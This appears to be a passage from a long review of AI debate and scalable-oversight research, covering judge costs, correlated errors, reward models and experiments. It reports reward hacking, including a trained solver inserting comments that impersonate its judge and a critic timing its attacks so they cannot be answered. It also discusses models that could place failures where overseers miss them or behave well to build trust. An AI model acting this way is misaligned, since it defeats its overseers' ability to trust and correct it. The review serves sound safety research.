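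Different models, however, tended to fail at the same places. When two models both made an error somewhere in a chain, their first errors fell on the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with 5.4% if the positions had been independent. These were coding errors, not oversight failures, but Guards could also share blind spots. If some trick fools every Guard, all the steps fail together. Multiplying the success rates then underestimates how often a chain of fixed length succeeds, as it does for tax pipelines whose errors all fall on the same transactions. But adding steps can't remove the failures caused by that trick.

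A different problem arises if people check the top system only through reports that pass down the chain. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that when each supervisor sees only the previous layer's output, further layers can't add information about whether an answer is true. If the first supervisor can't distinguish a false statement from a true one, no later supervisor can either. The proof doesn't cover chains that pass on additional evidence, such as a record of the documents a system retrieved. It also doesn't cover a Guard that examines the next system directly, as in the model by Engels and colleagues.

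### Chains that researchers have run

Nobody appears to have repeated the four games with newer models. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) offers a theory of how to allocate oversight and says the fitted curves lack one. It is also doubtful that those curves extend to human overseers, and the first overseer in a chain may well be a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between human and AI judges that a fit to AI judges alone would miss.

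Other researchers have trained models in chains, where a small model teaches a larger one, which then teaches the next. Burns and colleagues had earlier found that intermediate sizes could help on chess puzzles. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found the opposite with a method in which the student learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's own answers. Only the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, had expert training. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 77.7% when this model taught it directly, and at most 76.8% when taught through intermediate models. Chains also did worse than direct teaching for students with three and seven billion parameters, and longer chains scored slightly lower than shorter ones.

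*Trust Functions* (2026) reports gains from filtering teachers' answers in a chain of successively larger models trained on strategy games. The chain started with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and at each step the student learned from the teacher's answers that a learned filter had selected as seemingly trustworthy. The final 14-billion-parameter model scored 48.2, against 39.1 for a chain without the filter. It also did better than models of the same size that learned directly from either the weakest teacher or the strongest one, or that trained on the same number of correct answers.

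The teachers and students in these experiments made unintentional mistakes and had no incentive to hide them. Filtering can stop such mistakes from accumulating, which is the training equivalent of making each step safer. If a student deliberately gave convincing wrong answers, the filter would have to work as a Guard, and its success rate would have to be included in the same product.

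## What human judges can supply: noise, shared errors and hours

All the schemes in the preceding sections depend on people, and their proofs assume those people have particular properties. In prover-estimator debate and in the sampling protocol of Li and colleagues, the judge has one fixed answer to each question, which counts as the truth. In the 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge's answers to a question can vary, but each must be an independent draw from the same distribution. Neither model of the judge accounts for fatigue or for misconceptions that judges share.

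Real raters are less reliable. Long Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the raters OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, an early model that learned from human ratings, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues tested people on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Those who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields spent more than half an hour on each question, with web access, and answered 34% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

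### The price of a human query

Suppose a judgment takes two minutes and a rater costs $50 an hour, both round figures chosen for illustration. One query then costs $1.67, and the query counts from earlier sections convert as follows.

| Use of human judgment | Answers | Working time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dispute in cross-examination, judge never varies | 1 | 2 minutes | $1.67 |
| One question in a sampling debate, ρ = 4, five levels | 4,714 | 157 hours | $7,900 |
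| The same with ten levels | 4.8 million | 80 years | $8 million |
| One challenge with a varying judge, after every estimated saving | 92,000 | 1.5 years | $153,000 |
| One challenge with a varying judge, as published | 19.9 million | 332 years | $33 million |

A thousand raters working at once could finish the 332 years of work in four months, but it would still cost $33 million. An organisation might pay that to settle one exceptionally important question. A training run with 10,000 challenged debates would cost about $330 billion.

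Two minutes is also a low estimate for many questions. In the caffeine review, raters have to decide whether a study contains a clear methodological flaw. If each decision takes half an hour, as the GPQA questions did, one challenge takes nearly 5,000 working years and costs about $500 million.

Some of these answers couldn't be collected even with unlimited money. A rater who sees the same study twice will mostly repeat the first answer, so 20 million independent answers require about 20 million raters. Few questions that need expertise have that many people qualified to answer them.

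### Noise that averages out

Random disagreement between raters is the easiest problem to deal with, because averaging reduces it. If people are evenly split on a question, the share of "yes" answers among *N* raters has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{N}$, so each further decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as much human work. Measuring the true share to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 96 answers, or about three hours of work. Measuring it to within one point takes 9,604 answers, or eight working weeks, and measuring it to within a tenth of a point takes 960,000 answers, or 16 years.

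A fixed panel might avoid much of this work. If a developer defines human judgment as the answer of a randomly chosen member of a panel of 500 experts, asking all 500 gives the exact share of "yes" answers, so a challenge takes 500 answers instead of 20 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't discuss this option, though their proof appears to allow it. The guarantee would cover only what this panel thinks. At *K* = 1, Alice would have to predict the exact number of "yes" answers, because the allowed error of 1/600 is smaller than one expert's share of the panel, 1/500. The experts would also have to answer consistently. If each departs from their usual answer 5% of the time, the measured share typically moves by about one percentage point, or six times the allowed error.

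Better individual judgments reduce the number needed. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of open problems about human supervision, includes weighting raters by their confidence, pooling their answers and letting them discuss a question first. It also lists the question of whether raters should spend more time on each rating and produce fewer. If raters' errors are independent and each rater is right 70% of the time, a majority vote needs 31 raters to be right 99% of the time. If each is right 80% of the time, it needs 13. Spending longer to gain that accuracy therefore saves time overall if each judgment takes less than about 2.4 times as long. In theory, people should decide both the easiest and the hardest questions quickly, because extra thought changes little in either case.

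UK AISI notes that auditors who see almost nothing but acceptable material find it difficult to stay alert for rare failures. Sampling debates give judges this kind of material. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, a dishonest Alice may present the judge with a false final claim only once in a million debates.

### Errors that averaging preserves

If 60% of people share a misconception, a randomly chosen rater gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters gives it about 98% of the time. Adding raters makes the verdict more consistent but not more accurate. The debate theorems don't correct this kind of error, because they guarantee the conclusion that follows from people's answers, whatever those answers are.

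Debate may correct some mistaken beliefs that judges share. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) tested judges with either mainstream or sceptical views on contested factual claims about COVID-19. Their judgments were 10% more accurate overall when they heard two AI systems argue opposite sides than when they heard one adviser. The researchers knew about these beliefs in advance. The harder case is an error that no person has identified, though the system under supervision may have.

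Training can favour such errors even if the system has no plan to deceive anyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper about using AI agents for safety research, argues that optimising for human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pieces of work are flawed and reviewers catch 90% of the flaws. Then 1.1% of the work they approve is flawed. If training shifts the flaws towards kinds that reviewers catch only 20% of the time, the figure rises to 8.2%, although the system makes no more mistakes. UK AISI considers the worst case to be an advanced model that chooses where its failures occur, whereas standard learning theory assumes that failures are spread at random.

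### Letting Bob overrule the judge

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could cope with a judge who is wrong on some subset of questions. Irving proposed a way for it to do so in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution, and that nobody knows which ones.

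Under his rule, Bob names a category of questions on which he distrusts the judge. When the debate reaches one of these questions, Bob may replace the judge's answer with his own. The category can cover at most a fraction ε of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives every possible set of errors of that size. The outcome is less clear when their computing power is limited, since Bob can then name only categories he can describe efficiently.

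This protection makes it harder for honest debaters to defend true claims, especially with deeper arguments. In a tree where every split is a vote on 99 sub-claims with 66 in favour, reversing the result of one vote takes 17 errors. If all leaves count equally, reversing the conclusion of a tree with *d* levels takes errors on a fraction $(17/99)^d$ of the leaves. This is 17% at one level, 2.9% at two and 0.5% at three. If people may be wrong on 1% of questions, Alice can defend a true claim of this type only with a tree of one or two levels. She could use up to six if every vote were unanimous.

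The rule also depends heavily on the distribution of questions. One option is the questions that people normally answer. But trained debaters may steer towards unusual questions, so judges who are wrong on 1% of normal questions could be wrong on most of the questions they see in debates. A reader of Irving's post raised the opposite problem, that Bob might have too much power. If questions about one drug make up 0.01% of normal questions and ε is 1%, Bob can rewrite every answer about that drug, and Alice can't defend any claim that depends on those answers. The other option is the questions that trained debaters reach. Developers can observe these directly, but they can't assume that judges' error rate on normal questions also applies here.

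Bob's category is usually too large to write down. Irving solves this by saving a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, who says whether he would reject a given question. Cliff returns to the saved state after each answer, so he can't adapt to earlier ones. The protocol tests him on sample questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. Distinguishing a 1% rejection rate from a 2% rate takes roughly 2,400 samples, but no human time, because Cliff is a model. However, before the debate begins, Cliff has to anticipate everything he may need to reject. Building him up gradually is awkward because different branches can ask overlapping questions.

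In a comment on UK AISI's agenda, Irving described a milder version of the rule. If errors within the limit could reverse the answer, the protocol returns "uncertain". An honest Alice with a fragile argument then gets no verdict instead of losing.

Someone must also choose ε, and a reader asked how to measure it when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion in reply was to have larger and more expert teams spend longer on a sample of the questions. If such a team checks 300 questions and finds no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At 20 working hours per question, this takes three years of expert time. Getting below 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions and 30 years. The work doesn't have to be repeated for every debate, but it does when further training leads the debaters to new questions. The other suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops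 being useful and then lower it slightly. This takes much less work, but it sets ε by what developers can tolerate instead of by how often people are wrong.

### Evidence that fails together

In the original 2025 version of prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed making fragile arguments stable by replacing each question to a person with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence. Each piece had to be very likely to be right, whatever the others showed. They warned that nobody can verify this independence by asking the judge more questions.

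*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a 2026 post, works out what happens when the independence fails. Suppose each of nine pieces of evidence is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 80 million cases. If instead all nine rely on the same source, which is wrong 1% of the time, and have no other errors, the majority is wrong 1% of the time. Adding more pieces that rely on that source would not lower this rate. Checking pieces one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each still has an error rate of 1%.

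Weaker correlation also limits what more evidence can achieve. If the errors of any two pieces have a correlation of *c*, then *n* pieces reduce the variance of the average only as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

independent ones. At *c* = 0.01, this number never exceeds 100. The formula applies to raters too, and people who use the same platform and read the same instructions may well have slightly correlated errors. At that correlation, a poll on an evenly split question keeps a margin of error of about ten percentage points however many people answer. For 20 million answers to be worth even half as many independent ones, the correlation would have to be no more than about one in 20 million.

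"A hundred effective votes" can still sound safer than it is. With an error rate of 1%, a majority of 99 independent votes would be wrong less than once in $10^{70}$ cases. The post uses a standard inequality to bound the risk when only the individual error rate *p* and the correlation *c* are known. For a very large number of votes, the bound is

$$\frac{c\,p(1-p)}{c\,p(1-p)+\left(\tfrac12-p\right)^2}$$

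With both *p* and *c* at 1%, this allows a wrong majority about once in 2,400 cases.

A blind spot that corrupts only a bare majority of the evidence is worse than one that corrupts every piece, which the post presents as the worst case, because it can occur more often at the same error rate per piece. If five of the nine pieces fail together, a different five each time, the majority can be wrong 1.8% of the time while each piece is wrong only 1% of the time.

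This factor of 1.8 is the stability ρ of a unanimous vote of nine under the corrected definition from July 2026, which allows for errors that occur together. The stability calculation in the corrected main theorem therefore already accounts for the correlation that the post describes. But the old construction no longer works, because adding votes pushes ρ up towards 2 instead of down to one half.

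The objection still applies to whether the conclusion is true. If every study in a vote uses the same faulty dataset and the judge accepts them all, Alice and Bob will agree on a wrong answer even if both are honest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of ten research papers, each offering evidence that a new AI system isn't secretly pursuing its own aims. Suppose each paper would miss a problem 30% of the time. If the papers are independent, all ten miss it about six times in a million. If they share an assumption that is wrong 5% of the time, and all ten miss the problem whenever it is wrong, they all miss it at least 5% of the time. According to the paper, existing oversight protocols, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain evidence of this kind.

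Auditing past debates can help somewhat. If experts check whole groups of evidence together, a blind spot that affects 1% of groups has a 95% chance of showing up at least once in 300 groups. The post proposes using this measured correlation to decide how far to trust a vote. It acknowledges that a patient adversary could behave well until it had built up a good record. Measuring correlations only between pairs can also miss dependence that appears in larger groups.

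### Replacing the judge with a model

Developers usually reduce human work by training a reward model, which learns to predict people's judgments from a sample. Labeling 100,000 examples at two minutes each takes about 1.7 person-years and costs $167,000. The model can then judge every debate in the training run that would have cost $330 billion with human judges. If it states a probability directly, it needs only one call per challenge instead of 20 million sampled answers.

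The theorem then guarantees agreement with the model. Extending the guarantee to people requires a further assumption, and the Lipschitz constant *K* determines how strong that assumption must be. If the model's probabilities differ from people's by at most δ on every question, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K*δ. A computation that is right two thirds of the time with human judges is therefore sure to stay right more than half the time only if δ is at most 1/(6*K*). That limit is 17 percentage points at *K* = 1, 2.4 points at *K* = 7 and 0.017 points at *K* = 1,000.

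The requirement is demanding because it must hold "on every question." A reward model can be accurate on average and still have gaps, which debaters trained to win against it have an incentive to find. Testing the reward model therefore takes human answers to the questions that trained debaters choose. Measuring people's opinion to within five percentage points takes up to 384 answers per question. For 300 questions, that is about 115,000 answers at a cost of about $192,000, more than the original labels cost. Even then, the test could miss a gap that affects fewer than 1% of questions.

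A perfect predictor of human judgment would reproduce people's systematic errors. A model can also add errors of its own, and if it comes from the same family as the debaters, Bob may miss the same mistakes that the judge does. The model may react to arguments differently from a person, so imitating people's answers to isolated questions may not be enough. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* went further and built AI judges to imitate people with particular beliefs, but a judge that faithfully imitates a sceptic is useful mainly for predicting what sceptics will conclude.

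Giving human raters an AI assistant keeps a person involved, but raters may ignore good advice or follow bad advice without question. UK AISI lists both as open problems. In the second case, the rater adds two minutes of work without changing the assistant's decision.

### What cheaper computation can pay for

If the price of computation halves every two years, it falls 32-fold in a decade. A human judgment still takes two minutes, and wages may rise. Cheaper computation helps cross-examination with a consistent judge most, because the debaters do almost all the work. In the five-level tree with 99 sub-claims per split, the same money would, after a decade, cut each debater's computation from 110 days to three and a half.

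Prover-estimator debate also benefits, but it needs far more computation to begin with. In its ten-level example, the 86 human answers take only three hours, while Bob's computation takes 91,000 years per question. Reducing that to a day on the same budget would take about 25 halvings, or 50 years, unless a trained Bob needs far less computation than the bound. Each extra level adds more than two years.

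In amplification, cheaper computation would pay for more rounds and more votes, but it wouldn't make those votes independent.

Faster debaters help the sampling protocol little, because every debate ends with a human answer. At ρ = 4, ten levels still take 80 years of human work however fast the debaters become. In the published protocol for varying judges, the debaters' simulations become easier to run, but humans must still give 20 million answers. Developers could move this work to a machine by letting Bob predict the judge or by using a reward model. They would then be relying on predictions of human judgment, which they could test only by collecting more human judgments.

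## Debates of a few rounds against cheaper methods: the experiments

In the theorems, a debate runs for as many rounds as the argument has levels. In most debates that researchers have run, each side makes one to three statements. Nearly all of these debates are free-form: the debaters argue as they like, without the fixed sub-claims of a recursive protocol. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this form in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Such short debates compete with simpler methods that have no proof behind them.

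Debate has three main alternatives. In direct judging, the judge sees a question, and usually a proposed answer, and decides alone. In consultancy, one AI adviser argues for an answer and nobody replies. In a single critique, one AI system proposes an answer, another comments on it once, and the judge decides. If each statement and verdict takes one model call, judging a proposed answer directly takes two calls, a single critique takes three, and a critique with a rebuttal takes four.

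### What it means to beat a consultant

Experimenters often assign the consultant a side at random, so it argues for the wrong answer half the time. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, consider this a weak baseline. Debate may do better only because hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. The baseline is even easier to beat when consultants are stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result.

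Open consultancy lets the adviser choose its own side, which creates the opposite problem. On a sample of grade-school maths questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything it said would therefore be right just as often without overseeing anything.

Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much a system gains by telling the truth. If the judge gives the right answer probability $p_\top$ after a system argues for it, and gives the wrong answer probability $p_\bot$ after the system argues for that instead, the gain is

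$$\log p_\top-\log p_\bot$$

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the gain is about 0.29. Honesty brings a slightly higher reward, although the judge would also believe the lie. In a test with 100 maths questions and GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate rewarded honesty more than any other method did. Consultancy rewarded it less than a judge who ignored the AI system did, so debate's lead over consultancy came partly from the harm the consultant did.

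### Hidden passages, 2022 to 2024

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people judge debates of one and two turns, and found no significant improvement in their accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read the passage and the judge could not, but only with skilled human debaters and not with GPT-4. The judges had no strong opinions beforehand, so the experiment did not test whether debate can overcome a bias.

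In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues got a similar benefit from AI debaters, with both models and people as judges. The people spent more than a thousand hours judging. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained their debaters. Model judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but training consultants to persuade brought no such improvement.

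A debater who can quote a hidden passage gives the judge information as well as an argument. The theorems instead concern a judge who could read any part of the problem but can't do all the work. When experimenters gave judges the same information as the debaters, most of the benefit of debate disappeared. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered directly in the 2024 tests of this kind.

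Researchers at New York University tried to create a skill gap instead by asking people who couldn't program to judge debates about code. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, they dropped the project after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were too poor at arguing for wrong answers to easy questions.

### One critique with nothing hidden

In 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found larger gains with nothing hidden from the judge. One copy of a model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, a second copy said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. The tests covered 976 programming problems, 120 puzzles and five debater-judge pairs. Compared with open consultancy, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two.

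The score, called macro-F1, averages how well the judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones. In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a reader objected that this measure could favour debate. If half the answers are right, a judge who tosses a fair coin scores 0.50, while one who says "right" at random 90% of the time scores about 0.40, although both are correct half the time. Since consultants push judges towards saying "right", some of debate's gain could come from the measure.

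For the three pairs where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected hardly changed. This suggests that most of the gain was real, because a judge that merely said "right" less often would also have rejected more right answers.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. One judge that debate did not help, a 20-billion-parameter model, worked through the answer itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy. With a critic, that share fell to 16–31%, because the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

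The critic also adds computation, so the experiment included a consultancy with two independent consultants as a control. On the programming problems, this doubled consultancy's computation but did not close the gap to debate. The experiment did not include this control for the puzzles.

Two of the same researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, had published mostly negative results a few months earlier. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge the debaters' answers without any arguments worked at least as well as either method. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse an answer that sounded plausible, and the arguments made this worse. In the later experiment, the critic only had to assess one answer.

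### Debates in front of people

The human experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used 100 pairs of opposing statements about little-known technologies. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The judge read up to 600 words. Reading that much takes about two and a half minutes, or about $2 of the judge's time at $50 an hour. Each participant judged one debate, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic.

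Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a consultant and the same number of rounds, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the two groups started ten points apart. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which would give the final nine-point difference a standard error of nearly eight points. The debate group's final score also isn't clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. These results are stronger evidence that debate improved judges' accuracy than that it made them reliable.

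*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found a ten-point advantage for debate over consultancy, which is firmer evidence. In 448 debates about COVID-19 claims, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, whereas with a consultant it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. About seven of the ten points came from improvement during debate, and the other three came from the consultancy group's lower starting point and slight decline.

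A panel of judges may do better than a single judge. In the 2026 experiment, weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, though every extra judge has to read the whole debate.

The same debates had mixed effects on model judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. A developer who replaces human judges with a reward model can't assume that debate will help the model as much as it helps people.

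### Training against a weaker judge

Training puts more pressure on a judge than a single verdict does, because a system in training can learn reward hacking, or finding answers that score well without being right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic makes reward hacking harder in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model acts as the judge.

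The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, called Alice, on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems on its own and didn't change during training. For each solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and Alice's reward was the share of "yes" votes. In the debate version, a second copy of the model, called Bob, criticised the solution before the vote and received the remaining share as its reward.

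Under direct judging, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of her solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the gap between direct judging and training on the correct answers.

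A gain of two percentage points is small for an extra player, but keeping the gain as training continues matters more than its size. Kenton and colleagues could see when accuracy peaked because they had an answer key. A developer without one wouldn't know when to stop training, and under direct judging would probably train past the peak.

The two methods did not have equal resources. Debate needed a critique for every solution, and only half of each training batch went towards improving Alice's solutions. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, so debate took more steps to reach its peak. They tried two changes to direct judging, showing the judge pairs of solutions and making Alice number her steps, but both did worse than the plain version. They did not use the critic's share of the computation to improve the judge, so having the judge examine each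 solution for longer might have worked as well as debate.

Debate also needed a word limit, which appears in none of the theorems. Without one, Bob won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge found more convincing. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts it.

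In a similar experiment with smaller models, Wells and colleagues found that the solver became more accurate even as the critic learned to condemn correct solutions in strong language. An early version of that work put the cost of a training step with 512 debates at about $2.50, or half a cent per debate, so a hundred steps cost about $250. Having people judge those 51,200 debates at two minutes each would take about 1,700 hours and cost around $85,000, which helps explain why training experiments use model judges.

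### Imitating training by picking the best answer

The research group Arcadia Alignment found a way to test debate formats without training anything. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, then scored each complete debate. Drawing *n* solutions at random and keeping the one with the highest score imitates training a solver to win. If a solution ranks *r*-th from the bottom among *N*, the chance of keeping it is

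$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being picked when *n* is 1, 18% when *n* is 10, and 33% when *n* is 20. Researchers can increase the pressure on the judge by raising *n*, without writing any new solutions. They can do the same for the critic by keeping the critique that hurts the solution most.

The main results cover 28 questions about programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing and less accurate on the programming questions, but raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles. Adding a critic counteracted judge hacking on the programming questions and the Lean proofs.

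Having the critic try to win made no measurable difference to accuracy, which was about the same with the best of ten critiques as with one taken at random. If that holds in training, developers could use a fixed critic instead of training two opponents at once. Arcadia Alignment doesn't consider the question settled, because its estimates get noisier as the selection of critiques gets stricter.

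Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary training runs, where a fixed critic did no better than direct judging. This may be because selection only chooses among solutions the model already writes, whereas Alice can learn over many training steps what a fixed critic misses. The impersonation trick spread to almost every solution this way. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

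Arcadia Alignment also gave the solver a thinking budget as long as the longest debate transcript. Debate still did better on the programming questions and the puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs. Few other experiments account for the length of the debate.

The method is expensive because it fills in the whole tree of possible debates. Each question took about 52,500 calls to the debaters and cost about $500, plus $3 for judging. At the same price per call, stopping after the critiques would cost about $24, and adding one more round with 20 replies to every rebuttal would raise the cost to about $10,000. In actual use, a debate follows a single path, so its cost grows much more slowly with the number of rounds.

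### Whether more rounds help

Only a few experiments changed the length of the debate while keeping everything else the same.

| Experiment | Comparison | Effect of the longer debate |
|---|---|---|
| Sudhir and colleagues | Two or four turns | No significant effect |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | One critique, or further speeches by both sides | No measurable effect |
| Arcadia Alignment | Critique, or critique and rebuttal | More accurate on programming and puzzles, less accurate on Lean proofs |
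| Kenton and colleagues, standard judge | Critique, or critique and rebuttal | No advantage |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Critique, or critique and rebuttal | More accurate |

The tasks explain part of this pattern. A program is correct if it gives the right output for every permitted input, so a single failing input proves it wrong. A critic can name that input in its first statement, and the judge can check it. Under the 2018 theorem, longer debates are more powerful only on problems with further layers of "for every move there is a reply". Sudhir and colleagues suggest that grade-school maths problems are too simple to have such layers, which would explain their own result.

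The judge's ability also matters. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to 50 words. Alice's accuracy under the weakened judge with a rebuttal nearly matched her accuracy under the standard judge with only a critique. A rebuttal can therefore replace some of the judge's own reasoning, but letting the judge reason achieved about the same accuracy without one.

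More turns also give debaters more chances to manipulate the judge. In a four-turn version of Wells and colleagues' experiment, the critic learned to call a solution correct in its first critique and then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

A newer version of the image experiment in Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper comes closer to the optimal play that the theorems assume. The judge is a small image classifier that sees only 4 of an image's 36 cells. In debate, one player names what the image shows and both players then choose which cells to reveal, while in consultancy one player chooses all four.

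The experimenters calculated optimal play exactly for a judge trained on random cells. When the consultant switched from random choices to optimal ones, accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. Accuracy under debate stayed within four points of its starting level. This resembles the debate game in Engels and colleagues' work, where stronger debaters were no harder to judge. But averaging the judge's verdicts over random selections of cells did nearly as well as debate, which never beat it by more than 2.9 points.

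The experimenters then trained a separate judge for each method and let each method use 1,296 judge evaluations per image in its search. On handwritten digits, when the judge could see the named class, the consultant was right 94.4% of the time, debaters with two turns 93% to 94%, and debaters with four turns 88% to 89%. On altered pictures of clothing, debaters with four turns scored nine or ten percentage points lower than those with two.

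The experimenters had no clear explanation for this decline. The fixed budget may partly explain it, because the search at each turn becomes less thorough as debates get longer. With 1,296 evaluations, the search can cover 36 options per turn in a two-turn debate but only six in a four-turn debate.

If extra rounds help only sometimes, a program could determine when to stop. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026) tests this on a different task, comparing two chatbot answers. An advocate argues for each answer, and a judge scores both after every round. The algorithm ends the debate when the scores settle or the transcript exceeds a token budget. A second version has one round but gives each answer several advocates.

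Harrasse and colleagues report that the stopping rule gives a good trade-off between cost and accuracy. They also prove, under stated assumptions, that the chance of ranking the two answers wrongly approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. More rounds, like more raters, can't correct a judge who consistently prefers the worse answer. The experiments measured agreement with human ratings, so they don't show whether the judge picked the more truthful answer.

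### When the judge checks a few facts

Extra effort can also go into checking what the debaters say. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes debates about fictional countries. The debaters could read the background text, but the judge could not. An honest and a dishonest debater each made three statements. The judge could then ask another model that had the text a limited number of factual questions. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

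| Questions allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

One or two questions made the larger judge more than four times as likely to be wrong. The last row is less informative because it covers only 39 debates instead of 318. At the 1.9% error rate with no questions, 39 debates would contain fewer than one error on average, so twenty questions may be no better than none.

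The larger judge's new mistakes came mostly from misleading answers. In one case it asked whether the text said a country had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it. The other model answered "no", and the judge concluded that the honest debater had lied. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest.

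In cross-examination, an honest Bob chooses which step the judge checks, so the judge is less likely to waste the question on something irrelevant. This doesn't help if the answer is misleading, and the theorems assume that it never is.

### How far these debates are from the theorems

All of these experiments are far smaller than the sizes at which the proofs predict a saving. With three levels and five sub-claims per split, an argument has 125 leaves, which one person could check in about four hours. In the earlier examples, prover-estimator debate needed at least 44 levels to produce a saving, and cross-examination with a varying judge needed about 92,000 judged steps even in the best case. Guan and Hou's unsuccessful attempt to train prover-estimator debate appears to be the only test of the newer protocols with language models.

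The experiments therefore can't confirm or refute the growth rates. They show that a single critique can improve a weak judge's verdicts and slow reward hacking, and that further rounds have so far helped only in some settings. Most of the evidence comes from tasks where software can check the answer, and developers need debate least for those tasks.

Measuring how accuracy changes with the number of rounds would not be especially expensive. An 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 75% to 77% accuracy requires about 7,400 verdicts for each debate length. At two minutes per verdict, this is about 245 hours of human work and $12,000 per length, although longer debates would take longer to read. It would be harder to find thousands of questions that have known answers but need several layers of argument to settle.

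## Using a limit result in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. AI researchers borrowed the idea from industries where failures can kill people. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), AI researchers mostly use safety cases to justify a finished system, while those industries use them throughout a system's life to decide how to reduce hazards. Timing matters for overhead because a developer who works out the argument before training can still reject a protocol that needs too much computation.

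The debate-based sketch by Buhl and colleagues is unusual because part of its evidence is a mathematical proof. Its hypothetical AI system helps with research inside an AI company. One copy answers developers' questions and can't run code. A second copy, the agent, works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours on a question that would take a person one or two weeks. The agent sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre.

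The sketch makes four main claims about the agent:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent answers at most a small fraction of questions wrongly.
3. That fraction doesn't rise during deployment.
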